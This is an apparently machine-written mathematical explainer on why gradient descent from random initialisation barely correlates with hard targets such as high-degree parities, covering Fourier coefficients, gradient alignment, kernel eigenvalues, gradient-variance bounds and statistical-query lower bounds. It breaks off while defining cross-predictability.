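# Why gradient descent from random initialisation can fail to align with hard target functions in high dimension

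## What does it mean for an untrained network to align with a target?

Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, starts from random weights. Each step calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on labelled examples, then shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For some target functions this fails, even though the network could compute the target exactly with the right weights. The best-understood cause is present before training begins. When the number of inputs is large, a random network has almost no correlation with such a target, and small changes to its weights do not create any. Researchers call this correlation alignment, a use of the word unrelated to giving AI systems human values.

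### The network and one step of training

Two layers are enough for the problem to appear. The input x is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, with all 2^d such lists equally likely. The output is

N(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m).

Each of the m terms is a hidden neuron. Neuron j multiplies the inputs by its d weights w_j, sums the products, adds a bias b_j and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The most common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weight a_j scales the neuron's contribution to the network's output. With 30 inputs and 300 neurons there are 9,600 adjustable numbers.

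The target function f gives each input its label y = f(x), here also +1 or −1, and a loss scores the output against the label. The squared loss is ½(N(x) − y)². The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yN(x)), is zero once the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The correlation loss, −yN(x), has no lower bound, since scaling up a partly correct output keeps lowering it. This makes it a poor choice in practice, but its gradient is very simple and many proofs use it. One step of gradient descent replaces every weight θ_k by θ_k − η ∂L/∂θ_k, where η is the step size and L is the average loss. If the average is over all possible inputs, ∂L/∂θ_k is an entry of the population gradient, which has no sampling error.

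In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) study initial weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. This variance keeps the size of w·x at about 1 for any number of inputs d. Rademacher initialisation sets each weight to +1 or −1 with equal probability, so w·x typically has size √d unless the weights are divided by √d. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) compare both with an intermediate case, in which each weight is +1 or −1 plus a little Gaussian noise.

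### Correlation in a space of 2^d dimensions

The correlation of two functions f and g is the average of their product over the inputs, ⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)g(x)]. For functions with values +1 and −1, it equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree (O'Donnell, 2021). Two such functions have correlation ½ if they agree on three quarters of the inputs, and correlation zero if they agree on exactly half, in which case they are orthogonal. They are orthogonal in the usual geometric sense, because the 2^d values of each function form a vector and the correlation is the dot product of the two vectors divided by 2^d.

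In a space that large, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in D dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/D. If the first axis points along f, the first coordinate is the correlation with f, so the squared correlation averages 1/D, which here is 2^−d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−ρ/3) on the chance that the correlation exceeds √(ρ/D) in size, for large D. With 30 inputs, D is about a billion, a typical correlation is about 0.00003, and the chance of one above 0.0002 is less than one in a million.

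High dimension alone does not make a target hard, however, because neurons are not uniformly random directions. A neuron has only d + 1 parameters, so the functions it can compute make up a tiny part of the space, and some targets lie close to it. One such target is f(x) = x₁. A ReLU neuron without bias computes (w·x + |w·x|)/2. The absolute-value term is the same at x and −x, so it contributes nothing to the correlation with x₁, and the other term contributes w₁/2. For Gaussian weights of variance 1/d, the squared correlation therefore averages 1/(4d). With 30 inputs that is 1/120, millions of times the figure for a random direction.

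### Parities and the Fourier expansion

Parities are the standard hard case. Choose a subset S of the inputs and multiply them together:

χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S.

A parity is +1 if an even number of the inputs in a chosen set S are −1, and −1 otherwise, so flipping any single input in S flips the label. Its degree is the number of inputs in S. A parity is sparse if its degree stays constant as the input dimension d grows, full if S contains every input, and almost full if S omits a constant number of them.

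There are 2^d parities, one for each subset (the empty subset gives the constant 1), and any two of them are orthogonal. In the product of χ_S and χ_T, any input in both subsets is squared and equals 1, which leaves the product of the inputs that lie in exactly one of the two. Those inputs are independent and each averages zero, so their product averages zero. The parities are therefore 2^d perpendicular unit vectors in a space of 2^d dimensions, so they form a complete set of axes. Every function f on the cube of ±1 vectors is a unique weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion, and the weight on χ_S is the Fourier coefficient ⟨f, χ_S⟩.

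The majority of three bits shows how this works. The majority agrees with x₁ unless both other inputs differ from x₁, which happens a quarter of the time, so the correlation with x₁ is ¾ − ¼ = ½. The same holds for x₂ and x₃. With the triple product x₁x₂x₃ the majority agrees only when all three inputs are equal, on two of the eight inputs, so that correlation is (2 − 6)/8 = −½. The constant and the products of two inputs all have correlation zero, because the majority changes sign when every input does and they do not. Hence

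Maj₃(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

O'Donnell (2012) derives the same formula in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* by adding eight polynomials, each nonzero at only one input. The squares of the four coefficients sum to 1, as they do for every function with values ±1. Here each square is ¼, so the three degree-1 terms contribute three quarters of the total and the degree-3 term contributes one quarter.

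The correlation of any two functions is the sum, over all subsets, of the products of their Fourier coefficients. If the target is a single parity χ_S, only the term for S remains, so a neuron's correlation with the target is the neuron's Fourier coefficient at S. This is why the calculations for parities can be exact.

### What a gradient orthogonal to the target is

A gradient is a list of numbers and a target is a function, so it takes a further step to say that one is orthogonal to the other. The step goes through the derivatives of the output. For each weight θ_k, let φ_k(x) = ∂N(x)/∂θ_k. This is itself a function of x. For an output weight a_j it is the neuron σ(w_j·x + b_j). For the weight from input i to a ReLU neuron j, it is a_j x_i on the inputs where the neuron is active and zero elsewhere. Under the correlation loss,

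∂L/∂θ_k = −⟨f, φ_k⟩,

so every entry of the population gradient is, up to sign, a correlation between the target and one of these functions. "The gradient is nearly orthogonal to the target" means that all these correlations are close to zero.

One small gradient descent step changes the output by about η Σ_k ⟨f, φ_k⟩ φ_k(x) and raises its correlation with the target by about η Σ_k ⟨f, φ_k⟩². Because the correlations in this sum are squared, small ones add very little. If each of the 9,600 correlations had the size typical of a random direction with 30 inputs, 0.00003, a step with η = 1 would raise the output's correlation with the target by roughly 0.00001.

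The squared loss adds a second term to the gradient, whose entries become ⟨N, φ_k⟩ − ⟨f, φ_k⟩. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses this split to show that labels enter such a gradient only through correlations. The first term does not involve f, and it can be large. If a network's random outputs are well away from zero, training will shrink them, and the loss will fall for a while whatever the target is. Someone watching the loss curve could mistake this for learning. Abbe and colleagues isolate the informative part by subtracting the gradient that the same network would have if its labels were coin flips, and for both losses the remainder is −⟨f, φ_k⟩. The hinge loss behaves like the correlation loss at the start, since it equals 1 − yN(x) as long as all outputs are below 1 in absolute value.

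### Representing, identifying and finding a target

Alignment at initialisation does not measure what the network could compute. There are three separate claims here: a network can represent f, the examples determine f, and gradient training finds f. For parities, the first two are true in a strong sense.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, record that |S| + 1 ReLU neurons represent χ_S exactly, with weights of moderate size. The full parity thus needs only d + 1 neurons. The construction relies on the fact that a parity depends only on the sum s of the chosen inputs. That sum takes |S| + 1 values, the label alternates from each value to the next, and a zigzag of ReLUs can follow it. For two inputs,

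x₁x₂ = ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 2) + 2 ReLU(s), with s = x₁ + x₂,

which gives +1, −1 and +1 at s = −2, 0 and 2.

An algorithm can also identify the parity quickly from examples. If +1 is recoded as 0 and −1 as 1, the label becomes the sum of the chosen bits modulo 2. Each example then gives one linear equation in d unknowns, which record whether each input belongs to S, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time. A wrong subset fits a random example with probability ½, so with d + 10 examples, the chance that any of the 2^d − 1 wrong subsets fits them all is below one in a thousand. Elimination fails if a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, and the algorithm that Zhao cites for that case takes time 2^O(d/log d), which is far from polynomial.

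Parities become hard to learn when networks are trained with gradients. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a ReLU network with 10d hidden neurons on the hinge loss to learn the parity of a random subset of d inputs. A network this wide can represent every parity on d inputs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after what they considered a reasonable time. Such an experiment cannot rule out success after a much longer run, which is one reason the field relies on proofs.

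*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) cites an earlier result that gradient training can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, if the network and its starting weights are designed for the purpose. A claim that gradient descent fails on a target therefore applies only to a particular kind of network and initialisation, and the interesting cases are those in ordinary use.

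### Noisy gradient descent and weak learning

Most of the proofs concern noisy gradient descent, which adds fresh Gaussian noise Z_t to the gradient at every step:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η(∇L(θ_t) + Z_t).

The noise level τ, the standard deviation of the noise, limits how precise the gradients used in training can be. In exact arithmetic, a huge step size could turn even a tiny gradient into a useful update, but when the gradient is noisy, the same step size amplifies the noise too. Some versions add the noise after multiplying by the step size η, and some also clip large gradients so that scaling up the network's outputs can't get around the limit. Abbe and Boix-Adserà count training as efficient if the step size, the clipping limit and 1/τ grow no faster than a polynomial in d. Noise with an inverse-polynomial τ is mild, but it is still far larger than a signal of size 2^(−d/2).

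The theory sets a very low bar for success. Abbe and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, call a quantity noticeable if it is at least d^(−c) for some constant c as d grows, and negligible if it eventually drops below every such power. The 1/(4d) of the copying target is noticeable, while 2^−d is negligible. An algorithm weakly learns a target if the correlation between its final ±1 guesses and the target is noticeable. When d = 100, a correlation of 1/d means being right on 50.5% of inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà express the same idea in terms of squared loss, requiring the trained network to beat one that always outputs zero by a noticeable margin. Guesses with a noticeable correlation c meet this requirement when multiplied by c, which lowers the average of (N(x) − y)² from 1 to 1 − c².

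## Why does the first gradient contain almost nothing about a hard target?

For a parity target, every entry of the first gradient comes from Fourier coefficients of a simple function that indicates where a neuron is active. If the weights are Gaussian and the parity involves many inputs, these coefficients are tiny, and there is an exact formula for their average size.

### One entry of the gradient

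Take the two-layer ReLU network, the correlation loss and the target χ_S. Write 1{w_j·x + b_j > 0} for the threshold function of neuron j, which is 1 on the inputs where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient entry for w_ji, the weight from input i to neuron j, is

∂L/∂w_ji = −a_j E[χ_S(x) x_i 1{w_j·x + b_j > 0}].

The product χ_S(x)x_i is also a parity, on S without i if i is in S, and on S with i added otherwise. So the entry for input i is −a_j times the Fourier coefficient of the threshold function on that set, as Shoshani and Shamir show. For S = {1, 2, 3}, the entry for input 2 depends on the coefficient on {1, 3}, and the entry for input 7 depends on the coefficient on {1, 2, 3, 7}.

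Let c_S(w, b) be the coefficient of 1{w·x + b > 0} on S. The gradient entry for the bias b_j is −a_j c_S(w_j, b_j). The entry for the output weight a_j is a correlation between χ_S and the neuron's output. Since ReLU(s) = s·1{s > 0}, this correlation is a sum of threshold coefficients, each multiplied by one of the neuron's weights or its bias. The first gradient therefore depends on χ_S only through threshold coefficients on S and on sets that differ from S by one input.

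### The average over Gaussian weights

For a particular w, the coefficient has no simple formula, but the average of its square does. Shoshani and Shamir use this to prove Theorem 3, which covers a neuron without a bias. Unlike many hardness results, the theorem holds for each fixed set S, including the set of all inputs.

They begin by writing the square as a product of two averages, one over an input x and one over an independent input y:

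c_S(w)² = E_x,y[χ_S(x) χ_S(y) 1{w·x > 0 and w·y > 0}].

Now w appears only in the last factor, so averaging over w turns that factor into a probability: the chance that a random w has a positive product with both x and y. Only the direction of w within the plane through x and y matters, and for Gaussian weights that direction is uniform. If θ is the angle between x and y, the directions that satisfy both conditions fill an arc of π − θ out of 2π. Since cos θ = x·y/d, the probability is

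(π − θ)/(2π) = 1/4 + arcsin(x·y/d)/(2π).

It equals ½ when x = y, ¼ when the two are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposite.

The two inputs then merge into one. Let z_i = x_i y_i, which is again +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent across i. Then χ_S(x)χ_S(y) = χ_S(z), and x·y is the sum of the z_i. The constant ¼ averages to zero against the parity, which leaves

E_w[c_S(w)²] = (1/2π) E_z[χ_S(z) arcsin((z₁ + … + z_d)/d)].

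The arcsine has the power series t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …, with no negative coefficients. The j-th power of the sum z₁ + … + z_d expands into d^j products of j factors each. The average of such a product times χ_S(z) is 1 if every zᵢ with i in S appears in the product an odd number of times and every other zᵢ an even number of times, and 0 otherwise. A product of fewer than |S| factors cannot contain |S| different zᵢ, so every power below |S| vanishes. The remaining powers matter only when two inputs agree or disagree very strongly, which random pairs almost never do.

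To turn this into a bound, Shoshani and Shamir split the pairs at |x·y| = d/1.3. The chance of a larger value is at most 2 exp(−d/3.38), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean. For all other pairs, each surviving power is at most 1.3^(−|S|). The coefficients of the arcsine series have a finite sum, so adding up the remaining terms costs only a constant factor. The result, for |S| of at least 2, is

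E_w[c_S(w)²] < 6 exp(−|S|/4).

A companion theorem gives 8 exp(−|S|/4) when the neuron also has a bias drawn from the same Gaussian as its weights. The proof treats the bias as a weight on an extra input that is always +1. If the average squared coefficient is exponentially small, the coefficient is exponentially small for all but an exponentially small share of weight vectors.

The bound is loose for small sets. A threshold coefficient on a nonempty set has size at most ½, so its square is at most ¼, but 6 exp(−|S|/4) stays above ¼ until |S| reaches 13. The bound also does not depend on d. For |S| = 3 in high dimension, the main surviving term comes from t³/6, and the six orderings of the three inputs give the coefficient a mean square of about 1/(2πd³). This is only polynomially small in d, so sparse parities need separate treatment.

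### Exact values for the full parity

When S contains every input, χ_S(z) depends only on the number k of entries of z equal to −1. The parity is (−1)^k, the sum of the entries is d − 2k, and there are C(d, k) such z, the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d. The average becomes a finite sum:

E_w[c_S(w)²] = (1/(2π·2^d)) Σ_k (−1)^k C(d, k) arcsin(1 − 2k/d), for k from 0 to d.

For three inputs, the sum is 2(arcsin 1 − 3 arcsin ⅓) = 1.103, and dividing by 16π gives 0.0219. The table continues to 31 inputs. The typical size is the square root of the mean square.

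| Inputs d | Mean squared coefficient | Typical size | 6 exp(−d/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0219 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.00365 | 0.060 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.00071 | 0.027 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.00015 | 0.012 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00014 | 0.031 |
| 31 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000004 | 0.0026 |

At 31 inputs the true value is more than a hundred million times smaller than the bound. Almost all of the decline comes from the factor 2^d. The alternating sum falls only from 1.10 to 0.21 between d = 3 and d = 31, so by the end of the table two more inputs divide the mean square by a little over four. A Gaussian neuron aligns with the full parity no better than a random direction in 2^d-dimensional space does.

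A coefficient of this size is very hard to measure from data. The quantity being averaged, χ_S(x)1{w·x > 0}, is 0 on half the inputs and +1 or −1 on the rest. Reducing the sampling error to 0.000004 would take about 32 billion random examples, but only about 2 billion different inputs exist when d = 31. Zhao states the general rule that if every useful gradient entry is an exponentially small correlation, an algorithm that can only estimate correlations needs exponentially high precision or exponentially many queries.

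The table lists only odd d because the sum is zero for even d. The arcsine is an odd function, so the terms for k and d − k cancel. The same happens for every nonempty set of even size. Without a bias, the threshold function is ½ + ½ sign(w·x). The sign term flips when x becomes −x, but a parity of even size does not change, so the two have zero correlation.

The gradient entries for the hidden weights depend on sets one input larger or smaller than S, so the rule is reversed for them. For the full parity on four inputs, each hidden weight's entry depends on a three-input coefficient, whose mean square is exactly 1/96. On 30 inputs, the corresponding mean square is 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹. If the target is a parity on an odd number of inputs, at least three, these entries are exactly zero. The entries for the output weights are also zero, because a ReLU without a bias is half of w·x, which has degree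 1, plus half of |w·x|, which has only even-degree terms.

This value is exactly zero, unlike the exponentially small values in the table, because here the network cannot represent the target at all. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding result for inputs on a sphere, where two-layer ReLU networks without biases have no component at odd frequencies from three upwards. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) attributes this limit to the missing bias, since a shallow ReLU network with biases can approximate any continuous function.

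With biases, the signal is no longer exactly zero, but it is still tiny. If the bias is drawn from the same Gaussian as the weights, the coefficient for a set S of even size equals the coefficient of a neuron with d + 1 inputs and no bias, for the set made of S and the extra input. The coefficient for the full parity of 30 inputs therefore has the mean square in the table's last row.

### Weights with a large coefficient exist

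Some choices of w give a much larger coefficient. If w has entry 1 for each input in S and 0 elsewhere, the threshold function is a majority vote of the inputs in S. Shoshani and Shamir note that its coefficient on S shrinks only like 1/√|S| for odd |S|. For the full parity on 31 inputs, the coefficient is 0.072, about 18,000 times the typical size for Gaussian weights.

With equal weights, the neuron is active exactly when at most 15 of the 31 inputs are −1. If we group the input vectors into layers by their number of −1 entries, the label alternates from layer to layer, so the contributions of the active layers largely cancel. But the cut-off between layers 15 and 16 leaves C(30, 15) input vectors uncancelled, which is a fraction 0.072 of all 2³¹. With unequal weights, the neuron is active on only part of many layers, and the contributions left over from those layers nearly cancel as well.

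Gaussian weights almost never come close enough to such a vector to benefit. The mean square in the table implies that fewer than three Gaussian draws in a billion can give a coefficient as large as 0.072, so even 300 neurons have less than one chance in a million of including one. But changing the signs of a vector's entries doesn't change the size of the coefficient, so every vector of +1s and −1s gives as large a coefficient on the full parity as the vector of all ones. Rademacher initialisation draws exactly these vectors, and a later section covers the difference this makes.

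Small gradients at the start don't rule out training reaching weights where the gradients are large, so any proof about training also needs a separate argument for what happens after the first step.

### Adding neurons

A wide network has many gradient entries, so one might hope that they add up to something useful. Abbe and colleagues, in their paper on high-degree parities, define a measure of the total. Let Γ_f(θ) be the population gradient when f supplies the labels, and Γ_r(θ) the gradient when the labels are coin flips. The gradient alignment is the average squared distance between them over the random initial weights:

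GAL_f = E_θ‖Γ_f(θ) − Γ_r(θ)‖².

Under the correlation loss, Γ_r is zero, so the gradient alignment is the sum, over all parameters, of the average squared correlation ⟨f, φ_k⟩² between the target and the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter.

Their Proposition 1 bounds this sum for a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian weights and biases and a parity that involves at least half of the inputs. If P = md + 2m is the number of parameters, then

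GAL_f ≤ P·C′ exp(−Cd)

for positive constants C and C′ that do not depend on d or m. The proof bounds each kind of entry separately. As in Theorem 3, it writes the square with two independent inputs and lets k be the number of relevant positions in which they differ. The neuron's two pre-activations, w·x + b at the two inputs, are then jointly Gaussian with a correlation that is a linear function of k. Alternating sums of the form Σ_k (−1)^k C(n, k) p(k) vanish for every polynomial p of degree below n, so they cancel all the low powers in the series. This is the same cancellation as before in another form, and it also covers the output weights, where the ReLU replaces the threshold.

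P only multiplies a term that decays exponentially in d, so a polynomial number of neurons cannot make up for the decay. Suppose the target is the full parity on 30 inputs, and the network has m neurons, hidden weights of variance 1/d, output weights of variance 1/m and no biases. Each of the 30m hidden weights contributes 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ times the average of a_j², which is 1/m, so together they contribute 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at any width. Each output weight contributes 2.0 × 10⁻¹³. With 300 neurons the total is about 10⁻⁹, so a gradient step with η = 1 raises the output's correlation with the target by about one billionth. With a million neurons the total is only 2 × 10⁻⁷. For the total to reach 1, the network would need about five trillion neurons, and every ten additional inputs multiply that number by more than a thousand.

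The general theorems give much weaker guarantees than these figures. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average length of the whole gradient is at most exp(−|S|/9), provided that |S| is at least 72 ln(6mdσ), where σ is the standard deviation of every parameter. The width m appears only inside the logarithm, so doubling it raises the required |S| by about 50. But with 300 neurons and σ = 1, the full parity meets the condition only beyond about a thousand inputs. The proofs establish exponential decay, and the finite sum shows that it begins at a much smaller |S| than the theorem requires.

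Abbe and colleagues also computed the gradient alignment numerically for a single ReLU neuron under the hinge loss, which their proposition does not cover. With Gaussian weights, the alignment appeared to fall faster than any inverse polynomial in the number of inputs over the range they tested, which went up to 40 inputs.

Width can matter when the signal is only polynomially small. For parities of a fixed number k of inputs, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) show in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that the width needed to detect the target grows like d^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the error in each gradient entry. Their measure of width counts neurons that compute substantially different functions, so near-copies of one neuron do not increase it.

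### Gradient alignment as an eigenvalue

The same quantity has another reading that applies to any target. For fixed weights θ, define

K_θ(x, x′) = Σ_k φ_k(x) φ_k(x′).

This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a small gradient step on the example x′ moves the output at x. Write each squared correlation ⟨f, φ_k⟩² as an average over two independent inputs, then add up over the parameters:

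Σ_k ⟨f, φ_k⟩² = E_x,x′[f(x) K_θ(x, x′) f(x′)].

The right-hand side is the quadratic form of the target in the kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) prove this identity in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* and call the quantity the alignment of the target with the kernel. Averaging both sides over the initial weights shows that, under the correlation loss, GAL_f is the quadratic form of f in the averaged kernel K. An eigenfunction of K is a function that K only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. A target has a large gradient alignment if it lies mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and a small one if it lies along those with small eigenvalues.

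With Gaussian weights, K depends on x and x′ only through x·x′/d, so K(x, x′) = Φ(x·x′/d) for some function Φ. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, show that the eigenfunctions of every such kernel on the cube are exactly the parities. The eigenvalue of χ_S is

μ_|S| = E_z[χ_S(z) Φ((z₁ + … + z_d)/d)],

which has the same form as the earlier average, with Φ in place of the arcsine expression. It depends only on the size of S. The gradient alignment of a single parity is therefore its eigenvalue, and that of a general function is the average of the eigenvalues over its Fourier expansion, weighted by the squared coefficients.

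Yang and Salman also prove that the eigenvalues never increase along the even sizes, μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ …, or along the odd sizes. This gives a second explanation of the tiny gradient. Suppose d is even. There are 2^(d−1) parities of even size, and each has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the full parity. The eigenvalues of all the parities sum to the average of K(x, x), which is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output and grows only polynomially with d and m. So the eigenvalue of the full parity is at most that sum divided by 2^(d−1). For the network with 30 inputs and 300 neurons, the sum is 165, which gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a true value of about 10⁻⁹.

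The ordering holds for fully connected networks of any depth in the infinite-width limit, where the kernel is no longer random. Depth can flatten the spectrum, which helps the large parities. In one of Yang and Salman's examples, a 32-layer network with seven inputs, no biases and an S-shaped activation gives every odd parity the same eigenvalue. This result is for a related kernel, the one for training only the last layer. Equal eigenvalues are the best case the ordering allows, and even then the full parity gets only an equal share among 2^(d−1) parities.

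These results depend little on the inputs being drawn from the cube. Yang and Salman show that, for a fixed degree k, the k-th distinct eigenvalue falls like d^(−k), with the same leading constant whether the inputs are uniform on the cube, uniform on a sphere or Gaussian.

The eigenvalues also determine the speed of training if the kernel stays fixed. Under the squared loss, each step multiplies the error along χ_S by 1 − ημ_|S|. The step size η must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or the error along that eigenfunction grows. In the network with 30 inputs and 300 neurons, the largest eigenvalue is about 49, for the constant function. Even at the largest stable step size, the error along the full parity would need more than 20 billion steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7).

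Real networks change their kernel as they train, so these figures don't predict how they will perform, but the ranking of targets by difficulty can still hold. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues relabelled each photograph in CIFAR10, a standard image collection, with the sign of a chosen eigenfunction of the network's initial kernel. As the eigenvalue decreased, validation accuracy dropped steadily and ResNet18, a standard image network, took more steps to fit the labels. The order of difficulty was the same for the real networks and for fixed-kernel versions of them, though the fixed-kernel versions were more accurate on these targets.

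## Why do large families of uncorrelated targets defeat gradient methods?

The calculations for Gaussian weights depend on the network, so changing the activation or adding a layer would require new ones. An older argument works for every architecture and every setting of the weights, but it concerns a target drawn at random from a large family, not one particular function. It uses the fact that no function can correlate strongly with many mutually orthogonal targets, which applies to each derivative φ_k of the network's output at given weights.

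### The gradient-variance theorem

Let H be a family of |H| mutually orthogonal target functions, each with an average square of at most 1. Take any differentiable model N with weights θ, and let G(θ)² be the sum of the averages E[φ_k(x)²] over all its parameters. Write ∇L_h(θ) for the population gradient when h supplies the labels. Theorem 1 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues states that, for h uniformly random in H,

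Var_h(∇L_h(θ)) = E_h‖∇L_h(θ) − E_h′∇L_h′(θ)‖² ≤ G(θ)²/|H|.

This variance measures how much the gradient changes when the target changes. It has nothing to do with sampling noise.

The proof is short. Under the squared loss, entry k of the gradient is ⟨N, φ_k⟩ − ⟨h, φ_k⟩, and the first term is the same for every target. A random vector's average squared distance from a fixed point is smallest when that point is its mean. The variance is therefore at most the average squared distance from the vector with entries ⟨N, φ_k⟩, which is

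E_h Σ_k ⟨h, φ_k⟩² = (1/|H|) Σ_k Σ_h ⟨h, φ_k⟩².

For each k, the inner sum adds the squared correlations of φ_k with a set of perpendicular functions. By Bessel's inequality, a version of Pythagoras's theorem, that sum is at most E[φ_k(x)²]. Summing over k gives the bound G(θ)²/|H|.

The theorem also covers losses of the form r(yN(x)) where the slope of r is at most 1 in absolute value, such as the hinge and correlation losses. For labels ±1, the loss's derivative with respect to the output is A(x) + h(x)B(x), where A and B do not depend on h and B is at most 1 in absolute value. The A term is the same for every target, and the argument above applies with Bφ_k in place of φ_k. For both kinds of loss, the part common to all targets is the gradient on coin-flip labels, so the theorem also limits the gradient alignment averaged over the family.

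For the family of all 2^d parities, the bound is G(θ)²/2^d. In the Gaussian network with 30 inputs, 300 neurons and no biases, G² averages 165, so the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A wider or deeper network can help only by increasing G², which would have to grow exponentially with d. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Here it implies that the gradient differs from its average over the family by more than G/1000 for fewer than one in a thousand of the parities on 30 inputs.

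Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave this explanation for their own network's failure to learn parities at around d = 30. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, ran a similar test on images of a 13 × 13 grid of randomly black or white squares, labelled by the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers fitted its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, although Gaussian elimination would have needed only about 180 images to learn the parity.

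### Periodic functions and smooth data

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that the problem can arise for smooth input distributions, as it does for parities on the cube. Its targets are ψ(v·x), where ψ is a periodic function such as a cosine and v is a vector of fixed length and random direction. The inputs can follow a Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians or many other smooth distributions. For standard Gaussian inputs and the squared loss, the variance of the gradient is at most G² times a quantity of order exp(−c·min(d, ‖v‖²)), for some positive constant c. As with parities, this bound holds for any model. The Fourier transform of each target is concentrated near multiples of v, so the transforms of targets with different directions barely overlap.

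In one case the whole loss can be written down. Suppose the model is cos(2πw·x), the target is cos(2πv·x) and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The average squared error is

1 + ½e^(−8π²‖w‖²) + ½e^(−8π²‖v‖²) − e^(−2π²‖w−v‖²) − e^(−2π²‖w+v‖²).

The error is zero at w = v and w = −v, rises to about 1.5 at w = 0, and is almost exactly 1 nearly everywhere else. In Shamir's two-dimensional example, where v = (2, 2), a w at distance 1 from v has an error only about three billionths below 1. The error surface has no false minima, but it is so flat that it gives gradient descent almost no guidance.

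Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, extends the variance bound to families in which the target's values at two different inputs are almost independent. One example is learning with errors, the problem behind recent encryption standards, in which an attacker tries to recover a secret vector s from slightly wrong values of s·x modulo a prime q. With d coordinates and uniform inputs, the variance of the gradient is at most about q^(1−d/2), or around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ for the sizes in use. If each coordinate of x is instead below some smaller number a, the bound rises to about q·a^(−d/2). Takhanov's experiments suggest that the gradient then becomes useful, although the weaker bound alone doesn't prove it. Recent neural-network attacks on the problem first convert the data into inputs concentrated in this way. This kind of hardness therefore depends on the input distribution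 as well as on the family.

Parities are hard for gradient methods, but Gaussian elimination learns them easily. For periodic targets, *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them when the labels contain some noise.

### Statistical queries

Theorem 1 applies to a single gradient, computed at weights chosen independently of the target. After one step of training, the weights depend on the target, so the theorem no longer applies to them directly. A 1998 proof had already dealt with this difficulty in a more general setting.

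Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, studied learners that never see individual examples. Such a learner asks a yes-or-no question about an example and its label, specifies a tolerance α, and receives a number within α of the true probability that the answer is yes. An efficient learner asks polynomially many questions, with tolerances no smaller than an inverse polynomial in d. Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn parities, although nearly every other class of functions then known to be efficiently learnable from examples could also be learned this way.

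The answer to any such question depends on the target only through inputs where changing the label would change the answer. For a random parity, each input is equally likely to have either label, and the labels of any two different inputs are independent. (The exception is the input with every entry +1, which always has label +1 and so adds no variance.) The true probability is an average over 2^d inputs, each contributing a variance of at most ¼ and no covariance with the others. Its variance over the choice of parity is therefore at most 2^d/(4·4^d) = 1/2^(d+2).

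Suppose the learner receives, as the answer to each question, the true probability averaged over all parities. These answers do not depend on the target, so the learner asks the same questions whatever the target is, even if later questions depend on earlier answers. By Chebyshev's inequality, each answer differs from the true probability by more than the tolerance α for at most a fraction 1/(2^(d+2)α²) of the parities. With 60 input bits and α = 0.001, that is less than one parity in four trillion. After polynomially many questions, nearly every parity is still consistent with all the answers. The learner must output the same guess for all of these parities, and that guess can be close to at most one of them because any two parities disagree on half the inputs.

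The argument needs no unproved assumption about computation, because the answers do not contain enough information. It applies to gradient descent because every entry of a population gradient is an average over the data, so an imprecise gradient is a list of imprecise answers. Zhao gives a shorter count for questions about only the correlation between the label and some function q of size at most 1, which is the form gradient entries take after rescaling. The squared Fourier coefficients of q add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² parities can correlate with q at α or more. Finding an unknown parity therefore takes roughly 2^d·α² such questions.

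### Cross-predictability

Few families are perfectly orthogonal, and some of their members may be more likely than others. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, therefore use an average. The cross-predictability of a distribution over functions is

CP = E_{F,F′}[⟨F, F′⟩²],

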